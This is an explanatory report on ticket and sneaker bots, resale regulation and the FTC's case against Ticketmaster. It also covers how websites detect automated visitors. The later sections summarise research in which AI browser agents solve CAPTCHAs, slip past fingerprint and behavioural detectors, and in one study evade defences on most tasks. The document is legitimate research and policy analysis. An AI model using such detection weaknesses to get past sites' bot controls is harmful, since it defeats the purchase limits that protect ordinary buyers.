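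Some of the figures in the Key Investment Group case also suggest that Ticketmaster did not always enforce its ticket limits. The company used 49 accounts to buy 273 Taylor Swift tickets, an average of fewer than six each, so every account could have stayed within the six-ticket limit. But the 277 accounts it used for Springsteen tickets bought an average of 5.5 each when the limit was four. Unless the limit reset with each sale, Ticketmaster was failing to enforce it even on single accounts, which is the easiest check to make.

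How hard a platform fights automated buyers seems to depend a lot on who profits from them. Ticketmaster collects more fees when a broker resells a ticket through its resale service. Ryanair, which lost extra sales to travel agencies, worked much harder than Ticketmaster to keep them out.

The FTC's case relies mostly on the Act's second prohibition, which bars selling tickets that the seller knew or should have known were obtained by circumvention. The agency also accuses Ticketmaster of deceiving fans and artists about its limits and of hiding fees until checkout, and it is seeking civil penalties. On September 28, 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles let the case go ahead, as Houghton reported in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026). Ticketmaster called the lawsuit misguided and predicted that it would fail.

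The following month Live Nation accused the FTC of a "perversion" of a law Congress wrote to protect ticket sellers. It said Ticketmaster had spent more than $1 billion since 2010 fighting scalpers and had blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). Those figures don't really rebut the FTC's accusation, because a company can stop hundreds of millions of crude bots and still tolerate a few hundred brokers that bring it a lot of business.

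Live Nation's better argument is that punishing sellers whose purchase limits fail could lead some to stop setting limits or close their resale services, and fans might then buy from less secure sources. A seller that sets no limits can't be liable under the Act, because brokers have nothing to circumvent. This is a weakness in the statute, but artists ask for limits, and a ticket company that refused to set them would have to justify that to them. The FTC is also accusing Ticketmaster of knowingly helping brokers, which is much worse than failing to stop them. If the court requires proof of that knowledge, an honest seller whose defences fail should face little risk of liability.

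A harder question is whether a marketplace "sells" a ticket when a broker lists it there. Live Nation says the Act's phrase "sell or offer to sell" is too vague to apply to a ticketing platform. The answer will also matter for StubHub and its competitors, which, like Ticketmaster, earn fees on tickets that brokers list.

The court is unlikely to resolve this soon. In November 2026 the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike out 10 of the 12 defences in Live Nation's amended answer. They want a trial in April 2028, and Live Nation wants one in October 2028 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*).

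A separate antitrust case may change the company first. In April 2026 a jury found that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues. That monopoly helps explain why a venue unhappy with how Ticketmaster treated brokers could not easily switch to another ticketing company. More than 30 states want the judge to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation. That could give venues more choice, but Ticketmaster would still earn fees on both the first sale and the resale unless the order also addressed this.

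### Taking away the resale profit

Auctions can narrow the gap between a ticket's original price and its resale price. The economists Aditya Bhave and Eric Budish studied auctions that Ticketmaster ran in the 2000s, comparing what fans paid in them with what similar tickets sold for on eBay. The auctions roughly doubled performers' revenue from those tickets and, on average, nearly eliminated the profit from reselling, but they didn't catch on. In the earlier example, an auction gives the extra $150 to the artist, but the fan still pays $250. An artist who wanted fans to get in for $100 hasn't achieved that, and now gets blamed for the price.

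Tying tickets to the buyer's identity makes resale difficult without raising the price. A ticket to Britain's Glastonbury festival carries the registered buyer's photo, which staff check at the gate, and the festival resells returned tickets itself. A broker with 13,000 accounts would have to register 13,000 different people. But the checks slow down entry, and a fan who falls ill can't give the ticket to a friend. The system also conflicts with laws like New York's, which protect a buyer's right to transfer a ticket.

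Radiohead chose a milder version for its shows in Australia and Japan, with advance registration and resale only at face value through official channels, according to *The bots are stealing the last human part of music* (Anderson, 2026). Identity checks are harder to evaluate than the auctions, because the case for them rests more on examples like these than on price data.

A price cap regulates resale instead of the first sale. Vermont and Washington, DC, both approved caps of 10% above face value in 2026, according to Shearer's *How to Save Audiences $11 Billion on Live Events* (2026). Under such a cap, the $100 ticket could resell for at most $110. After the resale site took its 15% cut, the broker would receive $93.50 for a ticket that had cost $130 with fees.

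Shearer, a former official at the US consumer-finance regulator, wants to ban all resale above face value and hold resale sites liable as well as brokers. He estimates that American audiences lose $4.9 billion a year to sales above face value and save only $414 million when brokers sell at a loss. He is arguing for a policy, but his point about resale sites is good, because there are only a few large sites and regulators could watch them far more easily than thousands of brokers' accounts.

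The usual objection is that a cap pushes resale onto social media, where fraud is more common. Shearer thinks people exaggerate this danger, since digital tickets are harder to fake than paper ones and banks often refund fraud victims. Some expensive resale would surely continue. But a business like REPS needs to sell millions of tickets, which it would struggle to do through private messages.

Britain has moved from banning bots towards capping resale prices. Since 2018 it has been a crime there to use software to buy more tickets than the seller allows, with the aim of profit. Bot attempts continued, and Anderson cites British government research in which one ticketing platform blocked more than 40 million of them in a single month. In November 2025 the government announced that it would ban resale for more than the original price plus unavoidable fees. The change needs legislation, and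 by April 2026 campaigners were worried about delay. In August Shearer still listed the United Kingdom among the places considering a ban, while Ireland, France, Italy and several other countries already had one.

### Ticket sales in the autumn of 2026

In October 2026 the country singer Garth Brooks added a matinee in Kansas City because two evening shows had left many fans without tickets. More than 90,000 users joined the online queue, and Brooks' team said most of them were bots. The bots reportedly held seats across the floor and lower bowl, so real buyers could not get them. The venue and the ticket company AXS stopped the sale, and Brooks cancelled the matinee, according to Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026).

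A cancelled concert is worthless to resellers too, so if the bots did belong to brokers, they destroyed the value of the tickets the brokers were trying to buy. Each broker improves its own chances by sending more bots, and none has a reason to hold back to protect the sale as a whole.

Five days later the British singer Sam Fender postponed a presale for two stadium shows until the next morning, after what his team called a sophisticated bot attack. The ticketing platform confirmed that suspicious activity had caused technical errors. The singer RAYE received 1.8 million presale registrations for a concert in a hall that holds about 5,000 people, and said scalpers had used AI bots to flood the list. Registration makes speed less important, but it works poorly without an identity check because it favors whoever can submit the most fake names. Bots were not the only reason fans missed out,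 since even if nine registrations in ten were fake, there would still have been 36 real ones for every seat.

These three cases show that bot attempts on popular ticket sales are still not rare, despite a ten-year-old American ban and an eight-year-old British one. They don't prove that bots are more common than before, and only one concert was cancelled.

One reason may be that brokers can pay far less in penalties than they make from the tickets, as in Elite's settlement in July 2026. The broker had allegedly bought more than 100,000 tickets since 2022, exceeding the limit at about half of its events, and made over $3.5 million, or about $35 a ticket. It accepted a $10.8 million judgment without admitting or denying the allegations. Because it could not afford that sum, it has to pay only $300,000, or about $3 a ticket, unless it turns out to have lied about its finances.

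Even the full judgment, about $108 a ticket, would deter a broker earning $35 a ticket only if the broker expected at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay it. Brokers had little reason to expect that when the FTC had enforced the Act only once in eight years. The case against REPS could change their calculations, since a company that spent $1.3 billion on tickets may be able to pay a much larger penalty. But if one broker in twenty is caught and settles on Elite's terms, the Act costs brokers an average of 15 cents a ticket, compared with the $35 they earn.

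## How did shoe sellers respond to bots without a law to help them?

Shoe resellers don't face even the small penalties that ticket brokers do, because the BOTS Act covers only event tickets. Companies can openly sell software for getting around a shoe shop's purchase limits, and several have. Nike, Adidas and the shops that stock their shoes had to rely on how they designed their sales and on their right to refuse customers.

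### What a sneaker bot does

Before a limited release, the maker announces the shoe, its price and the time of the sale. When Nike released its "Pigeon" Dunk in 2005, almost 100 people queued outside a New York shop for four days, sleeping there through a snowstorm, according to BloombergQuint's *You Could Be Competing With Bots to Buy Gifts This Christmas* (2021). Each person could hold only one place in that line, but online one person can join hundreds of times.

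A sneaker bot first checks for stock. Jason Kent of the security company Cequence defended a sports retailer's website during a release in March 2021. He saw bots start searching for the new shoes' stock numbers about five minutes before the sale. They put each shoe in a basket as soon as its number appeared, then tried to pay with card details their users had entered in advance. By repeating this many times a second, one user could buy hundreds of pairs at a sale limited to one per customer. Vice reported that some bots also send their orders through proxies.

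By 2021 a trade had grown up around these programs. Cybersole charged about 5,000 subscribers £300 each for six months. Its founder had started out as a London schoolboy buying Yeezys with a simple script. The company capped subscriptions, partly because its users were competing with each other for the same few pairs. People who couldn't get a licence could rent one for $10 a day. Resellers swapped tips on upcoming releases in members-only chat groups called cook groups. One group's members ranged from teenagers to professionals who shipped shoes to China, according to The Business of Fashion. Resellers found buyers on resale sites such as StockX. A fan who wanted a single pair could also pay someone with a bot $20 to $50 to get it, which is close to what an AI shopping agent might do for its user.

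### Purchase limits and prize draws

A limit of one pair per customer works only if the shop can tell its customers apart. Otherwise, an operator with 500 accounts can buy up to 500 pairs.

Many sellers therefore replaced first come, first served with a prize draw, in which people enter during a set period and the seller picks winners at random. A draw removes the advantage of speed but not of having many accounts. Suppose 1,000 pairs go on sale, 50,000 fans enter once each, and 100 operators enter 500 times each. The operators then hold half of the 100,000 entries and win about half the shoes.

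| Type of sale | Fan's chance of a pair | Average pairs per operator |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, if bots beat every fan | 0% | 10 |
| Draw with no filter | 1% | 5 |
| Draw after the seller removes 60% of bot entries | 1.4% | 2.9 |
| Draw after the seller removes 98% of bot entries | 1.96% | 0.2 |
| Draw with exactly one entry per person | 2% | 0.02 |

The draw alone halves what bot operators get, and a good filter removes almost all of the rest. But even a perfect system only raises a fan's chance from 1% to 2%, so 98 fans in 100 still get no shoes and may still blame bots.

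The filter has to identify people, which is harder than running a raffle. Nike's *SNKRS Draw Rules and Terms and Conditions*, which apply to European draws on its SNKRS app, allow one entry per person and require a verified mobile number. A fan already has one, while the operator needs 500 but can use them again in the next draw. If a pair resells at a $200 profit, each entry in the unfiltered draw is worth $2 on average, so numbers that cost a few dollars each would pay for themselves within a few releases. When Glossy asked the maker of a program called AIOBot whether raffles had hurt his revenue, he said they had botted raffles too.

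A draw also protects only the shoes sold through it. In late 2022, bots were still buying up restocks on Nike's ordinary website and app before people could check out, according to Sole Retriever's *Nike Claims To Prevent 12 Billion Bot Calls A Month* (2022).

### Invitations for past losers

Nike also invited selected members to buy a shoe outside the general release. John Donahoe, then its chief executive, told investors in September 2021 that 90% of the invitations for one Off-White Dunk had gone to members who had missed out on an Off-White shoe in the previous two years (Hypebeast's *Nike CEO Claims Off-White™ Dunk Low Went To "Most Deserving" SNKRS Users*).

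This makes 500 brand-new accounts useless because they have no history, but it doesn't help much against an operator who has kept the accounts for a while. In the unfiltered draw above, each operator would have about 495 losing accounts, and a fan would have at most one. If Nike rewarded losing and did nothing else, the operator would regain its advantage over fans. Nike seems to know this, since it warns on its *Inside SNKRS* page that setting up multiple accounts could make an invitation less likely and that new "burner" accounts may lose access to launches. Invitations, like draws, therefore depend on Nike's ability to link accounts. They also put even honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

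Supply may have mattered more than whom Nike invited to buy. According to Complex, a Nike executive said in an internal meeting that the company had sold 500,000 pairs of the Off-White Dunk by invitation. With that many shoes, Nike could satisfy many fans even if it misjudged some accounts.

### Nike's right to cancel

In October 2022 Nike changed its American terms of sale to state that it could cancel orders placed with bots. It could already cancel suspected resellers' orders and close their accounts. According to Complex's *Nike Announces New Penalties for Resellers*, it now also reserved the right to charge them restocking fees and refuse their returns. The change to returns is probably the most useful, because resellers who can't return unsold pairs for a full refund can lose money when the resale price drops, so they have to think about which shoes will sell.

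Sole Retriever noted that Nike's terms let the company refuse a sale to a suspected reseller but did not explicitly forbid people to resell what they had bought. Nike's *Terms of Sale* (2026) for Europe do prohibit buying for resale, and they list signs of it, such as several accounts that share an address, phone number, payment account or IP address. A bot operator can avoid sharing any of these by paying for separate ones.

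Nike's European terms let it refuse an order without going to court if it has "reasonable grounds" for suspicion, an advantage Southwest lacked against BoardFirst. A contract exists only once Nike ships the shoes, so it can check the orders after a sale and refuse the suspicious ones.

That flexibility hurts customers when the seller cancels genuine orders by mistake. In September 2026 the company behind Pokémon cards cancelled thousands of orders for an anniversary release. Most seem to have come from bots, but fans reported losing legitimate purchases too (Parker (2026), in *Pokémon TCG Orders Cancelled In Push Back Against Scalpers*). Losing one order does more harm to a fan who placed only one than to a bot operator who gets a refund and still has 499 others.

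### How many entries come from bots?

Nike has published the most detailed figures. In November 2022 it said it removed up to 20 million bot submissions a month (Hypebeast's *Nike Discusses How It Protects SNKRS Releases From Bots* (2022)). By December 1 it claimed to stop as many as 12 billion "bot calls" a month, which is 600 times as many but in a different unit. A call usually means one request from a program to a server, and a bot can make hundreds of them while it checks for stock or tries to log in. In the same revision, Nike stopped claiming that it removed all the bot entries it found before choosing winners, and claimed only to remove "the majority of bots".

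Hypebeast's *Nike SNKRS Receives Almost 12 Billion Bot Entries Per Month* soon described the calls as entries. That can't be right, because the same article reported that a very popular Travis Scott shoe had drawn about 3.8 million entries, almost 1.9 million of them from bots. Nike would have needed more than 6,000 releases like that every month to reach 12 billion bot entries.

The Travis Scott figure is more believable, and it matches the example draw, in which half the entries came from bots. Nike also claimed to remove up to 98% of bots, which would have left about 38,000 in that draw. But Nike can't count the bots it mistook for people, so it doesn't know its true success rate. The rate also leaves out fans the filter rejects by mistake. If Nike had wrongly rejected 2% of the real entries in that draw, it would have shut out 38,000 people.

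Nike has a reason to publish large numbers, because they make its defences look impressive and give disappointed customers somebody else to blame. Security companies have a more direct reason. Akamai, whose clients included Nike and Adidas, was making almost $200 million a year from bot defence in 2021. When it warned of rising bot traffic that autumn, it was counting "potentially malicious" activity, which includes scrapers as well as buyers. None of these figures measures how many pairs ended up with resellers.

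In private, Nike put less of the blame on bots. At the internal meeting in October 2021, Ron Faris, who ran SNKRS, told colleagues that people often blamed bots for their losses but the main cause was a shortage of shoes. Nike had met 7% of demand on the app over the previous year, down from 13% in 2019 and 2020. Faris was defending his own product, but his explanation fits the draw above, where removing every bot still leaves almost everyone without a pair.

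### Consoles, graphics cards and the Grinch bill

During the pandemic, the same methods spread to goods that weren't meant to be scarce. Sony's PlayStation 5 was still reselling for more than $300 above its list price a year after its launch. *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots*, a 2022 study of cryptocurrency trading, cites Nvidia's graphics cards as an example of products that scalping bots bought as soon as they were in stock. Disrupted supply and high demand caused these shortages, but bots affected who got the goods and who paid extra. The economist Eric Budish, who had studied Ticketmaster's auctions, pointed out that shops such as Walmart had built their brands on selling at or below list price, so they were unlikely to raise prices when stock ran short.

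Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed a law for such cases. Representative Paul Tonko, who had worked on the BOTS Act, introduced a Stopping Grinch Bots Act in December 2023. It went to a subcommittee the next day and got no further, according to ProPublica's *Stopping Grinch Bots Act of 2023* (2023), which also lists three similar bills from other Congresses. Supporters introduced bills in both chambers again in December 2025. BillTrack50 (2025) lists the Senate bill as in committee, with no action since the day it was introduced. It will also lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

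The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Grinch Bots Act of 2025* (2025) would extend the BOTS Act's two prohibitions to online shops in general. It too would leave enforcement to the FTC and the states, so Nike couldn't use it to sue anyone. Unlike the BOTS Act, it would protect controls used "to manage inventory" as well as those that enforce posted purchase limits. The bill doesn't define that phrase, so an AI agent that solved a CAPTCHA to buy one toy for its user might break the law even if the shop had set no limit. The bill would apply to "any person", as the BOTS Act does, although Rep. Tonko's office's *Grinch Bots Fact Sheet* (2025) presents it as a ban on bots.

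### Do sellers want bots to succeed?

Many sneaker fans suspect that sellers don't mind bots. A pair sold to a bot brings in as much money as one sold to a fan, and a release that sells out in seconds gets attention. Lucas Titus, who founded the sneaker bot Cybersole, thought that big shops such as Foot Locker were ambivalent for this reason. In October 2020 he noticed that Foot Locker had stopped using Akamai's defences, which most bots couldn't beat, and he concluded that it had given up on stopping bots. Foot Locker wouldn't explain the change, though it said it was planning other changes. Titus had an interest in believing that shops welcomed his customers.

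Nike's internal slides from October 2021 are the best evidence against the view that it was happy for bots to win. "We are at risk of losing our most sneaker-obsessed consumer," one of them read. Nike worried that collectors were moving to New Balance and smaller brands because they saw its limited releases as a hype machine. Its app scored in the mid-20s for how fair members thought it was, and the company wanted 80. Kent had also heard from retailers that Nike's representatives talked about sending them more shoes after they proved they could handle a release well, which Nike would have had little reason to do if it were happy for bots to win.

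Still, the slides show what Nike feared but don't show what had happened to its sales. The number of active SNKRS users had grown by 57% in a year, so plenty of people kept trying despite losing. Nike probably benefited from sell-outs as long as fans believed they had a fair chance. Because it needs fans to believe this, it has a stronger motive to fight bots than Ticketmaster does, which earns money from resale.

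### Better defences or cheaper shoes?

Some bot operators gave up before prices fell. One told Jenkem in February 2022 that botting had been declining for a year and that he and his friends had mostly left. He blamed Foot Locker and Yeezy Supply, their two main sites, for changing how they released shoes. But he also complained that perhaps only one in four of Yeezy Supply's releases was worth buying to resell.

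Soon far fewer shoes could be resold at a profit. Altan Insights, a research firm, found an average return of minus 7% in 2022 across more than 100 popular releases on StockX, according to Axios' *Detroit's sneaker resale market takes a nosedive* (2023). Nike was producing far more Dunks and Jordan 1s, and Adidas had ended its Yeezy partnership. Dunks that had resold for three or four times their original price were available in ordinary shops, sometimes at a discount, according to The Business of Fashion. One seller interviewed in Front Office Sports' *Sneaker Reselling Was Once Easy Money. Success Is Now Complicated* (2026) estimated that a reseller might now need to sell 100 pairs to make $1,000.

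That works out at $10 a pair. In the unfiltered draw, an operator who wins five pairs at a $200 profit makes $1,000. If Nike removes 98% of bot entries, the operator makes about $39. If Nike removes none but the profit falls to $10 a pair, the operator makes $50. The fall in prices could hurt an operator almost as much as the best filtering Nike claims. It also cuts the operator's profit at every shop at once, while an operator blocked by one shop can try another or open more accounts.

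Better defences can't easily explain the fall in prices either. If they had kept shoes away from resellers, fewer pairs would have reached StockX, and prices there should have risen. Extra production and fading demand fit the evidence better. Nike's defences may still have mattered for the most popular shoes, for which bots were still making half the entries in 2023.

*It's OK, Pokémon And Retro Gaming Fans* (Plunkett, 2026) describes many resellers crowding into trading cards and old video games for profit after the sneaker boom ended. Scarce shoes can still attract them. In April 2026, an Adidas marathon shoe sold out and then reached $3,000 on the resale market.

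Nike's defences against bots will soon get a better test, because the company is cutting its supply of retro Jordans. The brand accounts for about a quarter of Foot Locker's revenue, according to Salpini (2026), in *What Nike’s Jordan pullback means for Foot Locker*. If resale prices recover in 2027 and bots don't win many of the shoes, there will be stronger evidence than there is now that Nike's defences work.

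## How do sites detect automated visitors, and why does detection not settle the matter?

Nike's claim to remove up to 98% of bots depends on telling software from people, and so did Ryanair's Shield. A site cannot see who is at the other end of a connection, so it has to guess from the number of requests, where they come from, the browser that sends them and what the visitor does on the page. Sites have kept adding new kinds of evidence since the 1990s because bot operators kept learning to fake the old ones.

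### Counting requests and blocking addresses

The oldest defence is a limit on how many requests one IP address can make. A person opens a few pages a minute, so an address that sends hundreds of requests in that time probably belongs to a program. Sites also check whether an address belongs to a data centre or has a history of abuse. Bot operators get around both checks by spreading their requests over many addresses, as Bidder's Edge did when eBay blocked it. Residential proxies make the blocks even less useful.

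An IP address alone is weak evidence of who is visiting a site. Fayolle and colleagues trained a program to identify which tool or person had visited their test websites, and it was right only 60% of the time when it used addresses alone. They also tested the free bot defence from Cloudflare, a company that helps deliver and protect more than a fifth of all websites. The defence let through simple scrapers that identified themselves by name, apparently because the requests came from university addresses with a good reputation.

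Blocking an IP address also blocks people who share it with a bot. Mobile networks and offices often put many users behind one address, and VPN users share theirs with strangers. Bot detection can also affect researchers who use crawlers to study the web. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) reports that most of the top million sites use content delivery networks that can detect bots, so a crawler may be blocked or get different pages than people do. Of the 81 research papers it surveyed, 83% did not discuss this problem.

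Proof-of-work, a newer method related to the request limit, makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation before the page loads. This takes almost no computing for one page, but the work adds up for a crawler loading millions. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, a proof-of-work program called Anubis stopped the simplest scrapers, which could not run the calculation, but did not stop any of the AI agents.

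### CAPTCHAs and the price of solving them

The word CAPTCHA dates from 2000, when the usual puzzle was a row of distorted letters that people could read and software mostly couldn't. Bot operators could pay a programmer to write a solver, but sites could change their puzzles faster than programmers could update the solvers, so it was cheaper to hire people to solve them.

In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested this trade by sending puzzles to eight solving services over about five months, one every five minutes. Seven services answered correctly 86% to 89% of the time, and the median wait was 14 seconds. The cheapest charged $1 per 1,000 puzzles. Workers had earned as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007, but by 2010 they commonly got $0.75, and some got $0.50. At the lowest wage, a $10,000 program that solved 30% of puzzles would have had to attempt over 65 million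 of them before it became cheaper than people. One service kept out Western customers by asking for the name of the Russian prime minister in Cyrillic.

Motoyama and colleagues argued that a CAPTCHA's security depends on how much it costs to solve relative to the value of what it protects. A fraction of a cent may discourage someone who wants to post a million spam comments, but not the ticket broker in the earlier example, who could spend up to $33 on each attempt. The 14-second wait was probably a bigger problem for brokers than the price.

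By 2023 software could beat people at many of these CAPTCHA puzzles. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds used on popular sites, then compared the results with the fastest automated attacks in earlier research.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
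|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA, tick a box | 3–5 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA, choose images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, choose images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |

The comparison is a little unfair to people. The accuracy figure for distorted text measures how often participants agreed with each other, and the average rises from 65% to 85% if differences in capitalization are ignored. The bot results also come from separate experiments, and sites may have changed the puzzles since then.

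CAPTCHAs are harder on some people than others. Participants took 0.09 seconds longer for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds more than a 20-year-old. People who can't see the images usually get an audio version, but two earlier studies that Searles and colleagues cite found accuracy of only 31% to 43% on those. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of 574 paid participants quit before the end, and participants were more than twice as likely to quit when the puzzles were part of creating an account. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of over 3,600 users of one version of reCAPTCHA, concluded that sites should stop using it.

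AI agents have weakened CAPTCHAs further. Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents, and three of them, including ChatGPT's, solved a CAPTCHA that had stopped every conventional script. New puzzles may distinguish people from agents again for a while. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes puzzles that people passed 98.8% of the time and that kept out the agents tested that February. Newer models have since replaced the ones in those agents, so the result doesn't show that the puzzles still work.

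### Browser fingerprints

A site can learn a lot about a browser without asking the visitor to do anything. Code on the page can read the browser's version, screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Even before the page loads, the site can see how the visitor's program sets up an encrypted connection, which differs slightly from one program to another. Together these details form a browser fingerprint. Sites compare it with the fingerprints of known bots and look for contradictions, such as a user-agent string with one browser version when the page's code detects another.

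Bot operators respond by altering the details, and commercial detectors have often missed them. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024) analyzed 507,080 requests from 20 bot services, collected in late 2023. Of two commercial detectors, DataDome caught 55% of the requests and BotD caught 47%. The two missed different bots. One service got 75% of its requests past DataDome but only 10% past BotD, while another did better against BotD. A site that used both would therefore have caught more requests, but it would also have had the false alarms of both.

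Some AI agents are easy to recognise this way because they always run on the same kind of machine. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, and by Wang and Vekaria, ChatGPT's agent had an unusual screen size and reported 13 processor cores. Fayolle and colleagues also found that the "stealth" modes of two other agents, Crawl4AI and BrowserUse, often made them easier to detect, in Crawl4AI's case because the details it altered were no longer consistent with each other.

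Using all their evidence together, Fayolle and colleagues identified the tool or person correctly 99.3% of the time. But the only people in the experiment were the researchers, using two computers. A public site also gets visitors with old phones, rare browsers or privacy software that hides fonts and screen size, and some of these visitors will look like badly disguised bots.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movements

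Behaviour separates today's agents from people better than browser fingerprints do. Wang and Vekaria recorded 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents and 546 sessions from 56 students. With every agent, the pointer jumped straight to the next button instead of moving across the page as it does when a person moves it. Several agents pasted text or filled in a field all at once. When told to type, Claude for Chrome left less than a thousandth of a second between keystrokes. The students typed more slowly and much less evenly.

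The researchers then trained a program to tell all eight groups apart. They scored it with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and reaches 1 when there are none. The program scored 0.82 using browser fingerprints and 0.999 using behaviour. The behaviour score dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a task the program had not seen in training, but adding fingerprints kept it above 0.93.

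Behaviour also takes time to observe, and a popular shoe may sell out before a shop has seen enough to identify a bot. Even with both kinds of evidence, Wang and Vekaria's program needed about a minute of activity to reach its best score. The method in *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguished six agents from people and older crawlers with 100% accuracy, but its F1 score after three requests was just over 0.6.

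Another weakness of many detectors is that they can only classify a visitor as "human" or "bot". In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested four such detectors on sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of them classified 30% to 39% of the sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third category, their detectors caught every session, even after the researchers replaced the agent's pointer movements with movements recorded from real people.

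The agents were detectable because the software operating the browser doesn't produce the stream of tiny movements that a physical mouse does. This result is fragile, because developers could change that software without changing the language model. Some of the difference may also reflect the tasks, since the human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs while the agents did other tasks. In November 2026, *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* reported that an agent built to avoid detection got through on 71 of 80 tasks on defended sites.

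Someone who gets around a page with a keyboard or a screen reader may produce no pointer movements, and a password manager fills in a form as abruptly as an agent does. A detector trained on students with laptops could easily mistake such visitors for software.

### What a 95% detector lets through

Suppose a sale of 5,000 items draws 1,000,000 visits, 20% of them automated. The site's detector catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags 1% of people, so it blocks 190,000 bots and 8,000 people. The remaining 10,000 bots are twice the number of items, and they could buy the entire stock if they are faster than the human visitors. The table shows how the result changes with the detector and the traffic.

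| Situation | Bots blocked | People blocked | Bots let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale, 95% of bots caught, 1% of people flagged | 190,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Sale, 55% caught, 1% flagged | 110,000 | 8,000 | 90,000 |
| Sale, 99% caught, 5% flagged | 198,000 | 40,000 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary day with 2% bots, 95% caught, 1% flagged | 19,000 | 9,800 | 1,000 |

The 55% is roughly what DataDome managed in the 2023 test. In the third row, the site makes the same detector stricter, which stops most of the remaining bots but blocks five times as many people. On an ordinary day, the original detector is just as accurate, but about a third of the visits it blocks come from people because there are so few bots. A setting that makes sense for a sale can therefore be wrong for the rest of the year.

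Sites know little about these mistakes because a customer who gets blocked usually leaves. The experiments on AI agents don't provide the missing information. Wang and Vekaria's best program made no errors, but its final test included only about 110 human sessions. Even if those sessions had been independent, a program with a true error rate of nearly 3% could have achieved the same perfect score. At the sale above, a 3% error rate would mean wrongly blocking 24,000 people.

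### Waiting rooms and verified identities

A waiting room holds visitors on a separate page and admits them gradually, often in random order. Waiting rooms were partly a response to overloaded servers, but a random order also removes the advantage of speed, as Nike's prize draws do. Changing the order of the queue can therefore matter more than improving the detector. If the sale above admitted visitors at random and each bought one item, the 10,000 undetected bots would get about 62 of the 5,000 items. With no detector, all 200,000 bots would still get only about 1,000.

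Bot operators adapt to waiting rooms by joining more times, as they apparently did in the queue for Garth Brooks' matinee. A waiting room also doesn't help fans who are at work when it opens or whose connection drops.

To limit how often one person can join, a site can ask for something that is harder to get in large numbers, such as a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. These checks measure, imperfectly, whether each account has a different person behind it, not whether a visitor is software. People can use SIM boxes to get around phone checks, and travel agencies got around Ryanair's card checks by switching cards. Glastonbury's photo check is much harder to get around.

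Stronger checks exclude or put off more people. Some people have no bank card or share a phone with a relative, and others have a phone but don't want to give a shoe shop their passport. For AI agents, a phone check has almost the opposite effect to a CAPTCHA, because an agent that buys one pair of shoes for its user can pass honestly using the user's phone.

### Agents in the user's own browser

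A local agent such as Comet or Claude for Chrome gets around most of these defences without any deliberate evasion. It shares the customer's internet address and most of their browser fingerprint, and an agent installed as a browser extension can use cookies from earlier visits. Wang and Vekaria found that the fingerprints of most local agents reflected the computers they ran on.

Wang and Vekaria also switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, but six of the seven agents still finished every task. The tools blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's own servers, while the agents in the users' browsers kept working. Cloudflare completely blocked only Manus, which runs remotely, and the researchers think this was because Manus identifies itself.

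Sites can still look at behaviour, but a person and an agent may both act during one visit. A customer might search for a charger herself, let the agent compare the results and then take over to pay. If the shop blocks the session when the agent makes the pointer jump, it also loses her order.

A shop with a perfect detector would still learn only that software pressed the buttons, and that software could belong to a reseller or to a customer who finds the site hard to read. Fayolle and colleagues note that a site might want to admit an agent that books a train ticket while keeping other bots out. Some of the older disputes were not really about software. A perfect bot detector would have let through the people whom ticket brokers hired, and perhaps BoardFirst, although the FTC and Southwest, respectively, objected to them just as strongly.

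### Signing requests instead of guessing

Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets an agent's provider declare its traffic in a way that others can't easily copy. Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts that May, and the current version is a September 2026 draft from a working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards. User-agent strings are easy to fake. Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that publishing a list of IP addresses is not a good enough alternative, because companies that rent computers from a cloud provider often share or inherit its addresses.

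The new method uses two matching keys, which are long numbers. The provider keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. When the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to calculate a signature, which it sends with an expiry time and the public key's address. The site fetches the public key from that address, stores it for later and checks that the signature matches. It can then allow, limit or block everything signed under that address, much as it does with IP addresses today.

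A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed the parts of the request it covers. In the draft's words, "It says nothing about who operates the Agent". The signature also doesn't show that the agent is harmless, that a customer asked for the purchase or that the site has agreed to the visit. It doesn't identify the user either, and the draft advises against giving each person a key because sites could use it to track them. A provider with a bad reputation can start again under a new address.

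The minimum signature covers the site's name and the provider's key address, but not the page requested or the contents of an order. Anyone who intercepted such a signature could reuse it on the same site until it expired, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Providers can make a signature cover more, but this takes more computing. A private key shipped inside a browser would be easy to extract, so makers of local agents would probably have to keep the key on their own servers and sign requests from there.

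Signing is voluntary, so a site still has to decide how to treat visitors that don't sign. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature shows neither that a visitor is human nor that it is hiding something. Most people's browsers will never send one. A site that wants to stop undeclared agents therefore still needs a detector, with the errors described above.

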